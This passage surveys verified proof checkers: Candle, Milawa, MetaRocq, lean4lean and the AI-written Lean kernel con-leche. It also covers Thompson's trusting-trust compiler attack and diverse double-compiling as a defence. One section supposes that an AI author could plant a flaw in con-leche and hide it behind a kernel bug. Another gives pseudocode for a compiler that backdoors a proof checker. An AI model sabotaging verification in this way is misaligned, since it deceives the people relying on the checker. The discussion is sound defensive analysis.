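The program depends on the operating system and on some C code for input and output. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, text from the reserved channel goes to standard output by default, with the rest of the program's text. Users can redirect it by editing a C function. Until they do, genuine theorems and imitations appear together on the screen. Anyone who receives proofs from a stranger should therefore send the channel's output to a separate file.

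People also have to read the formal definitions of HOL's rules and of the printed format, since an error in either would make the theorem less useful than it appears. The soundness proof by Kumar and colleagues is strong evidence for the rules, because it compares them with the meaning of the formulas. No comparable proof exists for the processor model, which engineers can only test against real chips.

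Verification also let Candle's developers make the kernel faster. Higher-order logic has no basic rule for calculation, so to prove that 5 + 9 + 1 = 15, HOL provers usually rewrite the sum one small step at a time. Abrahamsson and Myreen added a function to Candle's kernel that does such calculations directly, and proved it sound. In their experiments it made some calculations several orders of magnitude faster. An unverified prover could include a similar function, but its users would have to trust the extra code. That is risky, since Rocq's list of critical bugs includes faults in its machinery for long calculations.

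### Milawa's tower of checkers

Milawa, an earlier system, was verified down to machine code by a different route. In his doctoral thesis, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, Davis (2009) asked whether we can establish in advance that a useful theorem prover is sound. He started with a checker simple enough for people to examine and had it check the proofs about its more powerful successors.

Milawa's objects are natural numbers, symbols and pairs of other objects. Its functions are recursive programs in a small version of the programming language Lisp, and it has no types or explicit "for all". Its kernel is 1,700 lines long, according to *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015). The first 800 lines are the original proof checker, which accepts only proofs that spell out every step.

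Such proofs are enormous. When Davis and Myreen define a simple function that searches a list, Milawa requires a proof that the search always ends, and storing that proof takes 3,409,472 pairs. To make longer arguments practical, the kernel has a command called "switch" that replaces the checker with a program supplied by the user. The user must first prove a *fidelity claim* about the new program:

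If the new checker accepts a proof, then the original checker accepts some proof with the same conclusion.

The checker in use at that moment has to accept the proof of this claim before the kernel will switch.

For example, suppose that we have proved "A or B" and want "B or A". The original checker has no rule for this, so we have to take a detour:

1. A or B, which we have already proved.
2. (not A) or A, which is an axiom of the logic.
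3. B or A, from lines 1 and 2 by a rule called cut.

Milawa includes a function that extends any proof of "A or B" into a proof of "B or A". Davis proved that the original checker always accepts the result. A new checker can therefore go from "A or B" to "B or A" in one step, without running the function or storing the longer proof, because it is enough to know that the longer proof exists.

Davis did the same for much more elaborate methods, including a program that simplifies expressions using thousands of previously proved equations. He could not switch directly to the most powerful checker, because a complete proof of its fidelity claim would have been too large. Milawa instead switches checkers ten times, from Level 1 to Level 11, and each new level makes the next proof shorter. The added steps range from swapping A and B at Level 2 to applying a whole series of tactics as a single step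 at Level 11.

A fidelity claim is about the new checker as a function defined in the logic, but the kernel runs the checker as a Lisp program. If a user could define the two differently, the claim would provide no protection. The kernel therefore creates the Lisp program from the logical definition and does not let users redefine the kernel's own functions.

### Why the tower does not conflict with Gödel

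A fidelity claim compares two checkers without stating that the original never accepts a proof of False. If the original did accept one, it could prove every statement, and the fidelity claim would be true of any replacement. Milawa's higher levels make proofs shorter, but the ten switches show that Level 11 proves nothing that Level 1 could not, so Level 11 is consistent if Level 1 is. Milawa does not prove that Level 1 is consistent, and Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof.

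The tower needs the original logic to be sound, not just consistent. The theory T⁻, described earlier, is consistent but falsely proves its own inconsistency, so it also proves that every statement has a proof in T⁻. This is enough to prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts everything. If we built a tower like Milawa's on T⁻, the kernel would let us install this checker, which would then accept False. A consistent logic can prove a false fidelity claim because the claim asserts that a proof *p* exists, so it is not a Π1 statement.

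So the evidence for Milawa's foundation has to come from elsewhere. Davis originally relied on people examining the small checker. Davis and Myreen later used HOL4 to prove that everything Milawa accepts is true under the intended meaning of its logic. Kumar and colleagues point out that this proof needed no extra assumption about large sets, because Milawa's logic is weaker than HOL. Milawa's final theorem therefore goes further than Candle's, which shows only that accepted statements follow from the rules.

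### Milawa's machine code

Davis and Myreen divided their proof into three parts: the logic is sound, the kernel's source code follows the logic, and the machine executes the source code correctly. The last part was the hardest. A program in Lisp or OCaml runs on a *runtime*, software that manages memory and translates the program for the processor. An ordinary runtime has 15 to 50 megabytes of source code, while the critical part of an LCF-style prover has at most a few thousand lines.

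They avoided this problem by writing a runtime, Jitawa, specifically for Milawa. It consists of 8,200 lines of machine code that they verified in HOL4, plus 200 lines of unverified C that reserve memory before the verified code runs. Jitawa reads the Lisp source, compiles it while the program is running and reclaims memory that the program no longer needs. The final theorem covers the kernel and Jitawa together, and it holds no matter how people use the switch command.

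Milawa's correctness proof does not cover its user interface. For convenience, the interface lets users skip proofs and add any axioms they like. When they finish, they save their complete proofs to files, which the verified kernel checks.

In 2011, after a talk about Jitawa, Freek Wiedijk asked, "Can you do the same for HOL Light, please?" Abrahamsson and his co-authors trace Candle, which appeared eleven years later, to this question. Much of that time went into general tools, especially the CakeML compiler, which other verified programs now also use. The Candle proof was harder than Milawa's because higher-order logic is more complicated than Milawa's logic and an ML compiler is much more complex than Jitawa.

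### Metamath Zero and the less complete proofs

Mario Carneiro designed the proof checker Metamath Zero to be as simple as possible. It checks proofs in a basic first-order logic in which users can define other logics. It has no tactics and does not interact with users, who write their proofs in a separate, unverified program called MM1. Because the checker does so little, Carneiro does not need a verified compiler or runtime for a whole programming language. He aims to describe the processor in Metamath Zero's own logic and prove there that the checker's machine code follows Metamath Zero's rules.

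When Abrahamsson compared the systems in 2022, Carneiro had formalized the rules of Metamath Zero and a model of the x86-64 processor but had not connected the rules to any machine code, so the running checker was unverified. The project also has no formal account of what the formulas mean, so even a finished proof would establish only that the program follows the rules, not that the rules are sound. Because the proof would not establish soundness, Gödel's theorem does not stop Carneiro from using Metamath Zero to verify itself.

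Nipkow and Roßkopf's checker for Isabelle has also been proved correct relative to the rules, and it can be run. But as Abrahamsson points out, an unverified tool generates the checker's code, another unverified program converts Isabelle's proofs into the form the checker reads, and the whole system relies on an ordinary compiler and runtime. A bug in any of these could undo the guarantee even though the theorem still holds.

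### Which systems people can use in 2026

Candle has the most active community. The CakeML project was still publishing new work in 2026, and its website offers Candle for Linux computers with x86-64 processors. Candle is nearly a drop-in replacement for HOL Light, but some code needs changes because CakeML lacks some features of OCaml. In 2022 Candle could run most of the files that HOL Light loads at startup and many of its mathematical libraries, but its developers still had to adapt the rest. Some changes were small, such as renaming functions. Others required new code, including about 250 lines to display formulas and 285 lines for arithmetic with whole numbers and fractions.

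Davis modeled Milawa on the prover ACL2, and it is available as part of ACL2's library, the ACL2 Books. Milawa has only natural numbers, while ACL2 also has negative numbers and fractions, and Milawa programs cannot use files or arrays. People with large ACL2 projects therefore could not simply switch to it.

Neither system can check proofs written for Lean or Rocq, whose logics are forms of dependent type theory. Lennon-Bertrand (2025), in *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?*, noted that this family of logics still had no equivalent of Candle after thirty years of work. The kernels are fairly small, but proving them correct depends on many difficult facts about the logic. One is that every calculation the kernel performs terminates. This implies that the logic is consistent, so the logic cannot itself prove that the calculations terminate.

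## How far have the checkers of Rocq and Lean been verified?

Nobody has yet published a complete correctness proof for the official kernel of Rocq or Lean. They are much harder to verify than Candle's kernel, which can compare two formulas symbol by symbol, because they also have to calculate. In their logics, two expressions that look different can count as the same if they compute to the same result. But in October 2026 Lean's developers released con-leche, a separate checker with a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that a certain set theory is consistent.

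### Proofs that calculate

Rocq and Lean both use a kind of logic called *dependent type theory*, in which every statement is a type and a proof of the statement is a member of that type. The kernel checks a proof by computing its type and comparing that type with the statement.

Types can contain calculations. For example, one type consists of the lists of length 4, and another of the lists of length 2 + 2. If a user applies a theorem about the first type to a member of the second, the kernel has to discover that the two types are the same. Two rules define addition: *n* + 0 is *n*, and *n* + S(*m*) is S(*n* + *m*), where S(*m*) is the number after *m*. Since 2 is S(S(0)), the kernel computes

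2 + S(S(0)) → S(2 + S(0)) → S(S(2 + 0)) → S(S(2)),

which is 4. Expressions that the rules treat as the same are *definitionally equal*, and the code that compares them is the *conversion checker*.

The obvious method is to evaluate both expressions fully, then compare the results. This is certain to give an answer only if every evaluation ends, a property called *normalization*.

Normalization, the property that every computation stops, implies consistency. Suppose there were a proof of False that used no axioms. If computing it stopped, the result would either begin with a basic way of building a member of False or be waiting for the value of a variable. Neither is possible, because False has no way to build a member and a finished proof has no variables waiting for values. The computation would therefore never stop, which contradicts normalization, so no such proof exists.

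By Gödel's theorem, then, a consistent logic of this kind cannot prove that all its own calculations end. The limit applies to whether a program can run forever, as well as to what the logic can derive.

### MetaRocq

Matthieu Sozeau and his colleagues on the MetaRocq project wrote a checker for Rocq's logic in Rocq. They used normalization as an axiom to define the checker, because Rocq accepts a recursive function only with evidence that it always finishes. They then proved that the checker accepts only expressions that obey the logic's rules and, in later work, that it accepts every such expression.

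The axiom that normalization holds concerns Rocq's logic, not the checker's code. The theorem supports the checker only if this axiom is true, but in that case the proof rules out programming mistakes in the parts of the checker it covers, which is where testing is weakest.

MetaRocq does not verify Rocq's *guard checker*, which inspects recursive functions, but assumes that it works. Suppose we define a function *f* on numbers by *f*(*n*) = *f*(*n*). It never returns anything, so we could declare that its result is a proof of False. This is the toy checker's circular proof again. The guard checker prevents it by requiring each recursive call to use a smaller piece of the input. Leaving the guard checker unverified is a significant gap because it has been a source of soundness bugs, as *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) points out. Lean's kernel has no guard checker. It generates a single function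 for each inductive type, the *recursor*, and all recursion over that type uses it.

MetaRocq also lacks two features that Rocq's standard library needs, so it cannot yet check that library. One is *eta-conversion*, which treats a function *f* as equal to the function that takes *x* and returns *f*(*x*). The other is template polymorphism, which lets people use one definition, such as the definition of lists, in several universes. Lennon-Bertrand says the project has more than 200,000 lines and describes its theory as far from exhaustive.

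The work has exposed at least one bug in Rocq, which concerned a principle called strengthening. Under this principle, two equal expressions should stay equal after we delete assumptions about variables that neither of them mentions. This needs proof because a chain of equalities between the two might pass through other expressions that do mention those variables.

### What can be proved without normalization

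Someone who only wants to keep false proofs out does not need the kernel to answer every question. Lennon-Bertrand therefore divided the correctness of a conversion checker into separate claims and worked out which facts about the logic are enough to prove each one:

| Claim about the checker | Facts about the logic that suffice |
|---|---|
| When it answers "equal", the expressions are equal | Injectivity for types |
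| When it answers "not equal", they are not equal | Injectivity for types and for other expressions |
| It always answers | Injectivity for types, and normalization |

Only the first claim matters for soundness, because a wrong "not equal" or an endless calculation may stop the checker from accepting a valid proof but cannot make it accept an invalid one.

*Injectivity* for function types means that if the type of functions from A to B equals the type of functions from A′ to B′, then A equals A′ and B equals B′. A related property rules out equality between different kinds of type, such as a function type and the type of numbers.

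Without injectivity, a kernel could turn a valid expression into a meaningless one while computing. Suppose a function takes an *x* of type A and returns an expression *t*, and the rules also let us treat it as a function on A′. When we apply it to a *u* of type A′, the kernel replaces *x* with *u* in *t*. But *t* is only guaranteed to make sense when *x* has type A, so the result may not make sense unless A and A′ are equal.

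Proving injectivity is difficult because two function types may be equal only through a long chain of other expressions, and we cannot learn anything about their argument types, A and A′, from the last link. But injectivity does not imply that the logic is consistent, so Gödel's theorem does not rule out proving it in a weaker logic. MetaRocq and other projects have proved injectivity in logics weaker than the one they were studying.

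Lennon-Bertrand formalized these results in Rocq for a small type theory with functions, pairs, numbers and one universe. The formalization covers two conversion checkers. The first uses the types of the expressions it compares. For example, to compare a function variable *f* with itself, it introduces a new variable *y* and compares *f*(*y*) with *f*(*y*). The second, which is closer to those of Rocq and Lean, ignores types and immediately accepts *f* as equal to itself. Injectivity for types is enough to show that neither checker ever accepts unequal expressions as equal.

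A checker that never returns a result would also pass this test, so Lennon-Bertrand proved that the programs return "equal" whenever the step-by-step rules of their algorithms allow it.

The small theory leaves out Lean's rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. This rule could break the argument about "not equal" answers, because two expressions with nothing in common are equal if both prove the same proposition. Lean's kernel sometimes fails to recognize equal expressions anyway. Some of these failures are unavoidable because parts of Lean's type theory are undecidable, as Carneiro showed in 2019.

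### Lean4lean

Normalization is false for Lean, so Carneiro could not have assumed it. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found a calculation that never ends, which relies on the rule that all proofs of a proposition are equal. Carneiro gives a short Lean file in which comparing two ordinary numbers never finishes. This does not make Lean inconsistent, since a logic can be consistent without normalization. Carneiro's 2019 argument for Lean's consistency used his model in set theory instead.

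Lean4lean avoids the problem with a limit, called *fuel*, on how deeply certain calls can be nested. If a calculation goes more than 1,000 calls deep, the checker stops with an error. That limit is high enough for all of Mathlib. Every run now ends, and Carneiro can prove facts about the program by induction on the amount of fuel. However, lean4lean may stop with an error on a valid proof.

Lean4lean is a complete checker. It follows the official C++ kernel closely, doing the same things in the same order, so a flaw that Carneiro finds while verifying it is usually in the official kernel too. In the published tests, lean4lean took 58.8 minutes to check Mathlib and the libraries it depends on using one processor core, while the official kernel took 44.5 minutes. Carneiro attributes the difference mainly to Lean's compiler.

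The correctness proof is less complete than the program. Four functions in the kernel call each other in a circle: one compares two expressions, two simplify an expression, and one works out an expression's type. Carneiro proved that each does its job if the others do theirs, and then used the fuel limit to conclude that they all do. But the paper lists several gaps:

- The proof did not cover inductive types or projections, where several of the 2026 kernel bugs occurred.
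- It did not cover the code that adds a new definition or theorem to those already accepted. Carneiro considers this the most significant gap, since nobody can use a kernel without it.
- It relied on injectivity and on *unique typing*, the property that any two types of the same expression are equal. Both were still conjectures.

Carneiro published proofs of injectivity and unique typing in 2019, but one of the lemmas contained an error. Typing and equality depend on each other, so the proof divided them into numbered levels to avoid circular reasoning. According to the lemma, substituting an expression from level *j* into one from level *i* gives a result at the higher of the two levels, but the result may be at level *i* + *j*. Injectivity and unique typing are now conjectures, which Carneiro still believes. The argument for Lean's consistency still holds because it can reach the model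 without them, but the proof about the program needs them in some form.

The verification also exposed a soundness bug. Lean stores a number with each expression to show whether it contains variables still waiting for values. If the number is 0, the kernel skips filling them in. Carneiro tried to prove that this number was always right, but failed because it overflowed for sufficiently large expressions. Lean then printed an error but continued with the default value, 0. An attacker could exploit a version of this bug by wrapping a variable that stands for a universe in about 17 million layers of an operation that changes nothing. Lean would treat the result as containing no variable and could then derive that two different universes were equal. The attempted proof had to account for such expressions, which tests were unlikely to include.

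Lean's developers fixed the bug by making the program crash when the number overflows. But Carneiro's correctness proof still assumed that the stored number is right for every expression, which Lean's definitions contradict for enormous expressions. The program now crashes before it reaches those cases, but the logic does not represent the crash. Carneiro calls the assumption unsound, and a finished verification would have to replace it.

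In October 2026 de Moura expected the verification to be complete within a few months. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), there were rumors by early December that AI had finished the theory about Lean's type system, but nobody had published it.

### Breitner's first attempt

After the kernel bugs of July 2026, Breitner did not want to wait for lean4lean, so he began with a checker that would justify each step it took. He called this a *verifying* checker. Each time it accepts something, it also produces evidence for that verdict, whereas a *verified* checker has a single proof, made in advance, that covers every possible input.

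On July 30 he asked Claude to modify nanoda in this way. The new version contained a small LCF-style kernel for set theory and translated every Lean expression *e* into a description of a set, written [*e*]. When the checker simplified *e* to *e*′, it also had to prove that [*e*] = [*e*′]. When it decided that *e* had type *t*, it had to prove that [*e*] is a member of [*t*]. If a programming error led nanoda to take an illegal step, the proof for that step should fail. Users would have to trust the small set-theory kernel and the translation, but not the rest of nanoda.

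After a few weeks the program could handle a good part of Mathlib, but it was too slow because it had to construct and pass around so many statements about sets. The checker also lacked information that type theorists usually get from the typing rules. Suppose it is about to apply the function "take *x* and return *b*" to *a*. It may have established that the result belongs to some set, but this doesn't imply that *a* is in the function's domain. If *a* is outside the domain, replacing *x* with *a* in *b* may change the result.

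In ordinary type theory, injectivity helps fill this gap. Breitner's program had to recompute and check the types, although its verdict probably did not depend on this. He called this extra work the "certification tax". A verifying checker must do it every time it checks a proof, while a verified checker can leave the corresponding reasoning in its correctness proof. Breitner abandoned the program and published the code only for the record.

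### Building inductive types from simpler ones

The attempt produced a useful way to replace Lean's complicated inductive types. Breitner's tool, lean-inductive-models, constructs any inductive type that Lean allows from five basic ones: equality, quotients, a type with one member, pairs, and natural numbers. For example, we can represent a list as a pair of its length and a function that gives the item at each position.

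The hard part is reproducing the rules for calculating with the original type. Lean's kernel treats the two sides of such a rule as definitionally equal. For a constructed type, they may be equal only by a theorem, which the kernel cannot use automatically when it compares types. Set theory has only one kind of equality, so once we have proved that *a* = *b*, we can replace *a* with *b* anywhere. Breitner's tool therefore produces a Lean proof of each rule along with the construction, and anyone who interprets Lean in set theory can use these proofs directly.

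The official kernel already uses a similar reduction for nested inductive types, and the Collatz bug was an error in how it did this. Breitner thought that the theory behind the reduction was plausible and that mistakes were likely in the bookkeeping. Producing a proof of each rule guards against such mistakes, because a wrong rule should have no proof. He announced the tool on August 17 and suggested that it could help others who wanted to write a verified checker.

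### Con-leche's theorem

Con-leche is a new kernel written in Lean. According to de Moura, its theorem is that every *environment* con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is all the definitions, axioms and theorems in a development. A model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each expression of the type, so that all the definitions and theorems hold.

We can follow Carneiro's model of Lean and interpret a proposition as a set with at most one member, since all its proofs count as equal. A true proposition has one member and False has none. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, that proof would be interpreted as a member of the empty set, which is impossible. The theorem therefore rules out every programming error in con-leche's algorithm that would let a contradiction through, including errors like the Collatz bug and errors nobody has thought of.

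The theorem also addresses doubts about the logic, because it compares the program directly with what the expressions mean, as Harrison set out to do for HOL Light. Its statement does not involve Lean's typing rules, so a proof of this kind can succeed even if con-leche departs from them, as long as it accepts only what has a model.

The Lean Kernel Arena's results show that con-leche differs from the official kernel. In several corner cases that the Arena does not classify as relevant to soundness, con-leche accepts a file that the official kernel rejects. In at least one case, it rejects a file that the official kernel accepts. A proof that con-leche follows Lean's rules exactly would have had to account for each of these differences.

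The theorem cannot cover a file that adds False as an axiom, because no model can satisfy False. It also does not guarantee that con-leche will accept valid proofs.

### Who wrote the proof, and what it assumes

Claude's Fable and Opus models wrote both con-leche and its consistency proof, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner at the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so readers have to trust that kernel rather than Claude's reasoning, which introduces a circularity. As with any formal theorem, someone also has to read the statement and the definitions behind it.

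De Moura names one mathematical assumption, that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Gödel's theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. Con-leche's users assume little that is new, because the equivalence that Bresolin and Mamino describe means that anyone who relies on the full strength of Lean's logic already depends on the consistency of inaccessible cardinals.

The proof covers con-leche's algorithm as a Lean program, but not Lean's compiler or runtime. De Moura therefore calls con-leche "not bulletproof". The runtime includes a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and a bug there could make the compiled program accept a proof that the verified algorithm would reject. Candle's proof also covers the machine code that the processor executes.

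### Speed and coverage

Con-leche is faster than the official kernel. According to de Moura, it needed 0.69 times as many instructions to check Mathlib, and finished in about 100 seconds using eight threads. The Arena's later figures are better still. The times below are for checking Mathlib, which the Arena calculates from the number of instructions:

| Checker | Minutes for Mathlib | Valid proofs accepted, out of 150 | Invalid proofs rejected, out of 97 |
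|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | 33.7 | 150 | 97 |
| lean4lean | 40.3 | 143 | 97 |
| con-leche | 17.0 | 144 | 94 |
| con-ron | 9.6 | 144 | 94 |

None of these programs accepted an invalid proof. Con-leche declined to judge three invalid proofs and six valid ones, and judged the rest correctly. One of the six valid proofs is Cedar, a large development with an 863-megabyte export file. The other five are small tests of particular features. Lean4lean wrongly rejected seven valid proofs.

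Declining a file is safe, but it means that con-leche cannot yet replace the official kernel for everyone. It can already handle very large proofs. Both con-leche and lean4lean accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Verified checkers are slower than the fastest unverified ones. Nano-lean, written in Rust, checks Mathlib in 63 seconds by the Arena's measure and is correct on every test. Con-leche takes sixteen minutes longer, but it gives a much stronger guarantee for proofs from untrusted sources.

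### Con-ron

To guard against mistakes in Lean's compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that con-ron accepts a proof only if con-leche's checking algorithm would also accept it. Con-leche's consistency theorem therefore applies to con-ron too.

Aeneas translates a Rust program into Lean functions that can be reasoned about. Con-ron's guarantee holds only if this translation is faithful and the Rust compiler and runtime work correctly. Con-leche's guarantee depends on Lean's compiler and runtime instead. De Moura argues that because con-leche's algorithm has a consistency proof, any remaining soundness bug is most likely in Lean's compiler or runtime, and Rust is very unlikely to have the same bug. He therefore recommends running both checkers.

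Con-leche and con-ron deliberately share an algorithm, because a proof covers it, and differ in the layers the proof doesn't cover. This is a better use of a second checker than adding another program and hoping its mistakes are different. But both checkers are affected if the theorem's statement is weaker than it looks or the set theory is inconsistent. An independently designed checker such as nanoda can still help detect the first problem.

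### Keeping the proofs up to date

Verified checkers also need maintenance. Lean's developers are simplifying the official kernel and the rules it follows, in a project led by Arthur Adjedj. Each time the rules change, Breitner has to update con-leche and repair its proof. If a proposed change would make the logic inconsistent, the repair should fail and reveal the problem before the change reaches users.

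Con-leche's theorem does not cover the official C++ kernel, which most people still use when they write proofs. Verifying lean4lean would provide better evidence about that kernel because the two programs are very similar, but the evidence would still be indirect. A proof about lean4lean could not reveal a mistake that exists only in the C++ code.

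## Who checks the proof about the checker, and the machine that runs it?

Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction. But AI systems found several soundness bugs in that kernel in the summer of 2026, so a skeptic can ask why anyone should trust that check. The skeptic can also question the machine, because con-leche's theorem is about source code, while the program people run depends on a compiler, a runtime, an operating system and a processor, any of which could be faulty or sabotaged.

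### One proof and a flawed kernel

The circularity doesn't defeat the case for con-leche, which only requires the official kernel to be right about one file, the one containing con-leche's proof. If that file is a valid derivation, kernel bugs that other files could exploit don't matter.

The toy checker still accepts valid proofs when its line-order test is removed. We can find out whether the missing test matters for a particular proof by restoring the test and checking the proof again. Lean's developers can likewise recheck con-leche's proof whenever they fix a kernel bug. If the proof still passes, it did not depend on that bug, though it may depend on others that nobody has found yet.

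A proof is unlikely to rely on such a bug by accident. All eight bugs of 2026 required deliberately constructed input. An honest author who makes a mistake in ordinary Lean code nearly always gets an error message.

A more serious worry is that a dishonest author could plant a mistake in the checker and use a kernel bug to hide it, especially since Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof. Breitner, who supervised the work, wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. Some attempts may have gone unnoticed, but few people are better placed than Breitner to notice them.

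Even an invalid proof would not necessarily harm con-leche's users, because the theorem might still be true. For a user to be deceived, con-leche must contain a mistake that went unnoticed because the proof was invalid, and the user's file must exploit that mistake. An attacker who discovers a new kernel bug today also cannot change a proof that is already published, but gets another opportunity each time Breitner revises con-leche and repairs its proof.

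### Rechecking the proof

Running con-leche's proof through other kernels guards against a bug that only the official kernel has. The proof is a single file that needs checking once per version, so it is practical to use many checkers, including slow ones. Breitner counted 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena in December 2026.

Independently written checkers can share mistakes, and an author can search for a proof that several of them wrongly accept. But the author can test the proof only against checkers that exist at the time. Anyone can write another checker later and run it on the same file, so an exploit would have to get past that checker too to stay hidden.

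The Arena already has a test file named con-leche. According to Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, a kernel written from scratch in Rust, rather than adapted from nanoda, accepted this file in 2.65 minutes. Anyone who relies on such a result should check that the exported file includes the final consistency theorem, since a file from an earlier stage of the project might not.

Con-leche can also check the proof of its own correctness, but its acceptance would be weak evidence, because a bad proof might exploit a bug in con-leche. A rejection would be more informative, since it would mean either that the proof is invalid or that con-leche cannot handle a valid proof.

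Rechecking can help even when the second program is not very independent. In a December 2016 mailing-list discussion, Tobias Nipkow explained that Isabelle's proof rechecker shared much of its code with the rest of the system. The rechecker still rejected a circular proof under discussion. None of these checks would help if Lean's logic were inconsistent.

### Reading the theorem and the proof

Even if every kernel in the Arena accepted con-leche's proof, the theorem could still be useless. If the definition of a model allowed False to stand for a set with a member, the statement "every environment con-leche accepts has a model" would not rule out a proof of False. The theorem would be equally useless if "accepts" referred to a simplified function instead of the one users run. Someone has to read these definitions to rule out such mistakes. Reading them would not reveal an exploit hidden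 in the proof, so the proof still needs rechecking.

Pollack points out that readers also need a list of the assumptions used in the proof. The proof is too long for them to search by hand, so a program has to compile the list, and readers have to trust that program.

In the 2016 discussion, Paulson suggested going further and making the proof itself readable. The author would state each intermediate result, so that a mathematician could inspect the steps "using no tools but the human eye". He called this "a different type of confidence", meant to complement kernels and separate checkers. He explained that some mathematicians are suspicious of even a verified prover on a verified compiler, because its correctness proof looks to them like thousands more lines of code.

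A human reader is unlikely to make the same mistake as a kernel, so a human check is worth adding. But Mark Adams objected that such a check does little for proofs with highly automated steps. His example was Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, where programs handled many of the inequalities. A mathematician reading such a step has only the program's output to follow.

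People are also worse than machines at noticing small gaps. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, observes that it is usually much harder to get a proof past a machine than past a knowledgeable mathematician, and that machine proofs have too much detail rather than gaps. For con-leche, a sensible compromise is to read the main argument, which its developers have written up separately, and let the kernels check the details.

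### Does belief in a proof have to be social?

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected to believing a proof because a machine has checked it. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. Colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it in their own work, and they tend to find mistakes along the way. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought nobody would do this for long, tedious proofs about programs, so a machine-checked proof could not gain credibility gradually. People would have to accept it as "a pure act of faith" or reject it.

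Pollack accepts that confidence in mathematics comes from a social process, but denies that machine-checked proofs are outside it. He proposes that readers understand a simple checker, use it to recheck the proof, and compare their results. A few widely used checkers can then earn a reputation, much as textbooks do. He compares believing a proof indirectly, through a checker, to using a lemma. The reader first establishes that the checker is reliable, then applies that fact to a proof too long to read.

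Lean's recent history supports Pollack on this point, because confidence in its kernel changed by degrees. It fell when outsiders published proofs of False, and the developers responded with repairs, new tests and new checkers. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis still have a point about reading, because a community that only runs checkers may overlook a bad definition that a reader trying to understand the argument would have noticed.

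Mathematicians have always accepted some results without reading the proofs. *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014) notes that a mathematician often has no access to a proof and must still form an opinion about the result. Paulson, however, does not consider acceptance by the mathematical community sufficient. Discussing a paper that did, he compared this view to "justification by faith".

Pollack had hoped to show that believing a machine-checked proof raises no philosophical problems beyond those of an ordinary proof, but he concluded that he had not fully succeeded. A person can read a small checker, but not the compiler, operating system and processor beneath it. Engineers could verify those layers, but the resulting proof would be too long to read and would need a trusted proof checker. In Pollack's words, this "cannot be well founded", because the verification was supposed to establish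 that a proof checker can be trusted.

### Thompson's compiler

Reading or verifying a checker's source code does not protect the checker from a sabotaged compiler. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described this danger in a security review of the Multics operating system. Thompson later made the attack work, and his *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) showed how to build such a compiler without leaving a trace in any source code.

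He began with programs that print their own source code. These resemble Gödel's sentence G, which we built by putting a formula's own code number into the formula. A self-printing program contains a template and inserts the template into itself. It can also carry and print any amount of extra code.

Next, Thompson showed that a compiler's executable can contain information that its source code does not. The C compiler is itself written in C. Suppose we want it to support `\v`, a symbol for the vertical tab character, whose number is 11. The first time, we have to write 11 in the compiler's source. Once we have compiled and installed this version, we can change the source to define `\v` as `\v`. The installed compiler translates the symbol to 11 when it compiles the new source, so the number passes from one executable to the next although it no longer appears in the source.

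Thompson used the same method to hide a backdoor. His target was the Unix program that checks passwords, but a proof checker would do just as well. In outline, the sabotaged compiler is:

```python
def compile(source):
    if is_proof_checker(source):
        source = add_backdoor(source)
    if is_compiler(source):
        source = add_both_tests(source)
    return translate(source)
```

The backdoor might make the checker accept any proof that contains a secret number. The attack then proceeds as follows:

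1. The attacker adds the two tests to the compiler's source and compiles it with the honest compiler.
2. The attacker installs the result as the official compiler and deletes the tests from the source.
3. Someone else recompiles the compiler from its clean source. The installed compiler recognizes the source and puts both tests back.
4. Whoever compiles the proof checker, even from perfect source code, gets the backdoor.

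The third step needs a self-reproducing program, because the compiler has to insert a complete copy of the code that does the inserting.

Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs. His version had a bug that made the compiler one byte longer each time it recompiled itself. He recalled in 2021 that the group noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the self-reproducing part, but he was not sure they ever realized what was going on.

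Verifying a compiler's source code does not rule out a Trojan horse in its executable. *Compiler Verification Revisited* (Goerigk, 2000) proves this by constructing a compiler executable that contains a Trojan horse but passes standard validation tests and correctly rebuilds itself from its own source. To exclude such an attack, a proof has to cover the executable, as the proofs about Milawa and Candle do.

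### Checking one compiler with another

A second compiler can expose Thompson's attack. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), first presented in 2005, develops a method that Henry Spencer suggested in a short post in 1998. Let A be the suspect compiler's executable, S its published source code, and T another compiler for the same language.

1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A, which confirms that the compiler can reproduce itself.
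2. Compile S with T, and call the result B. It will normally differ from A, because two compilers translate the same source into different machine code. But if T is honest, B behaves as S specifies.
3. Compile S again, this time with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A has not been tampered with, A and B are two translations of the same source, so they do the same thing when they compile S, and C should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's tests, C will lack them, because neither T nor B inserted them, and the comparison will fail. It can also fail for harmless reasons, such as the compiler writing the current time into its output.

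The compiler T can be slow, buggy or even backdoored, as long as its flaws don't affect the result of this particular compilation. To stay hidden, the attacker must have sabotaged T in a compatible way, but the defender can choose T after the attack or write a new compiler.

*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a formal proof that the method works under stated assumptions. Wheeler rechecked the proof with a separate tool and tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, one of the most widely used, and a small Lisp compiler that he had deliberately corrupted. A successful comparison shows only that the source code accurately describes the executable, so someone still has to read the source for backdoors and mistakes.

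The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler designed as a starting point for rebuilding a whole operating system, also used the method. They compiled Mes with three major versions of GCC on three Linux distributions and got identical results. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three setups had so much in common.

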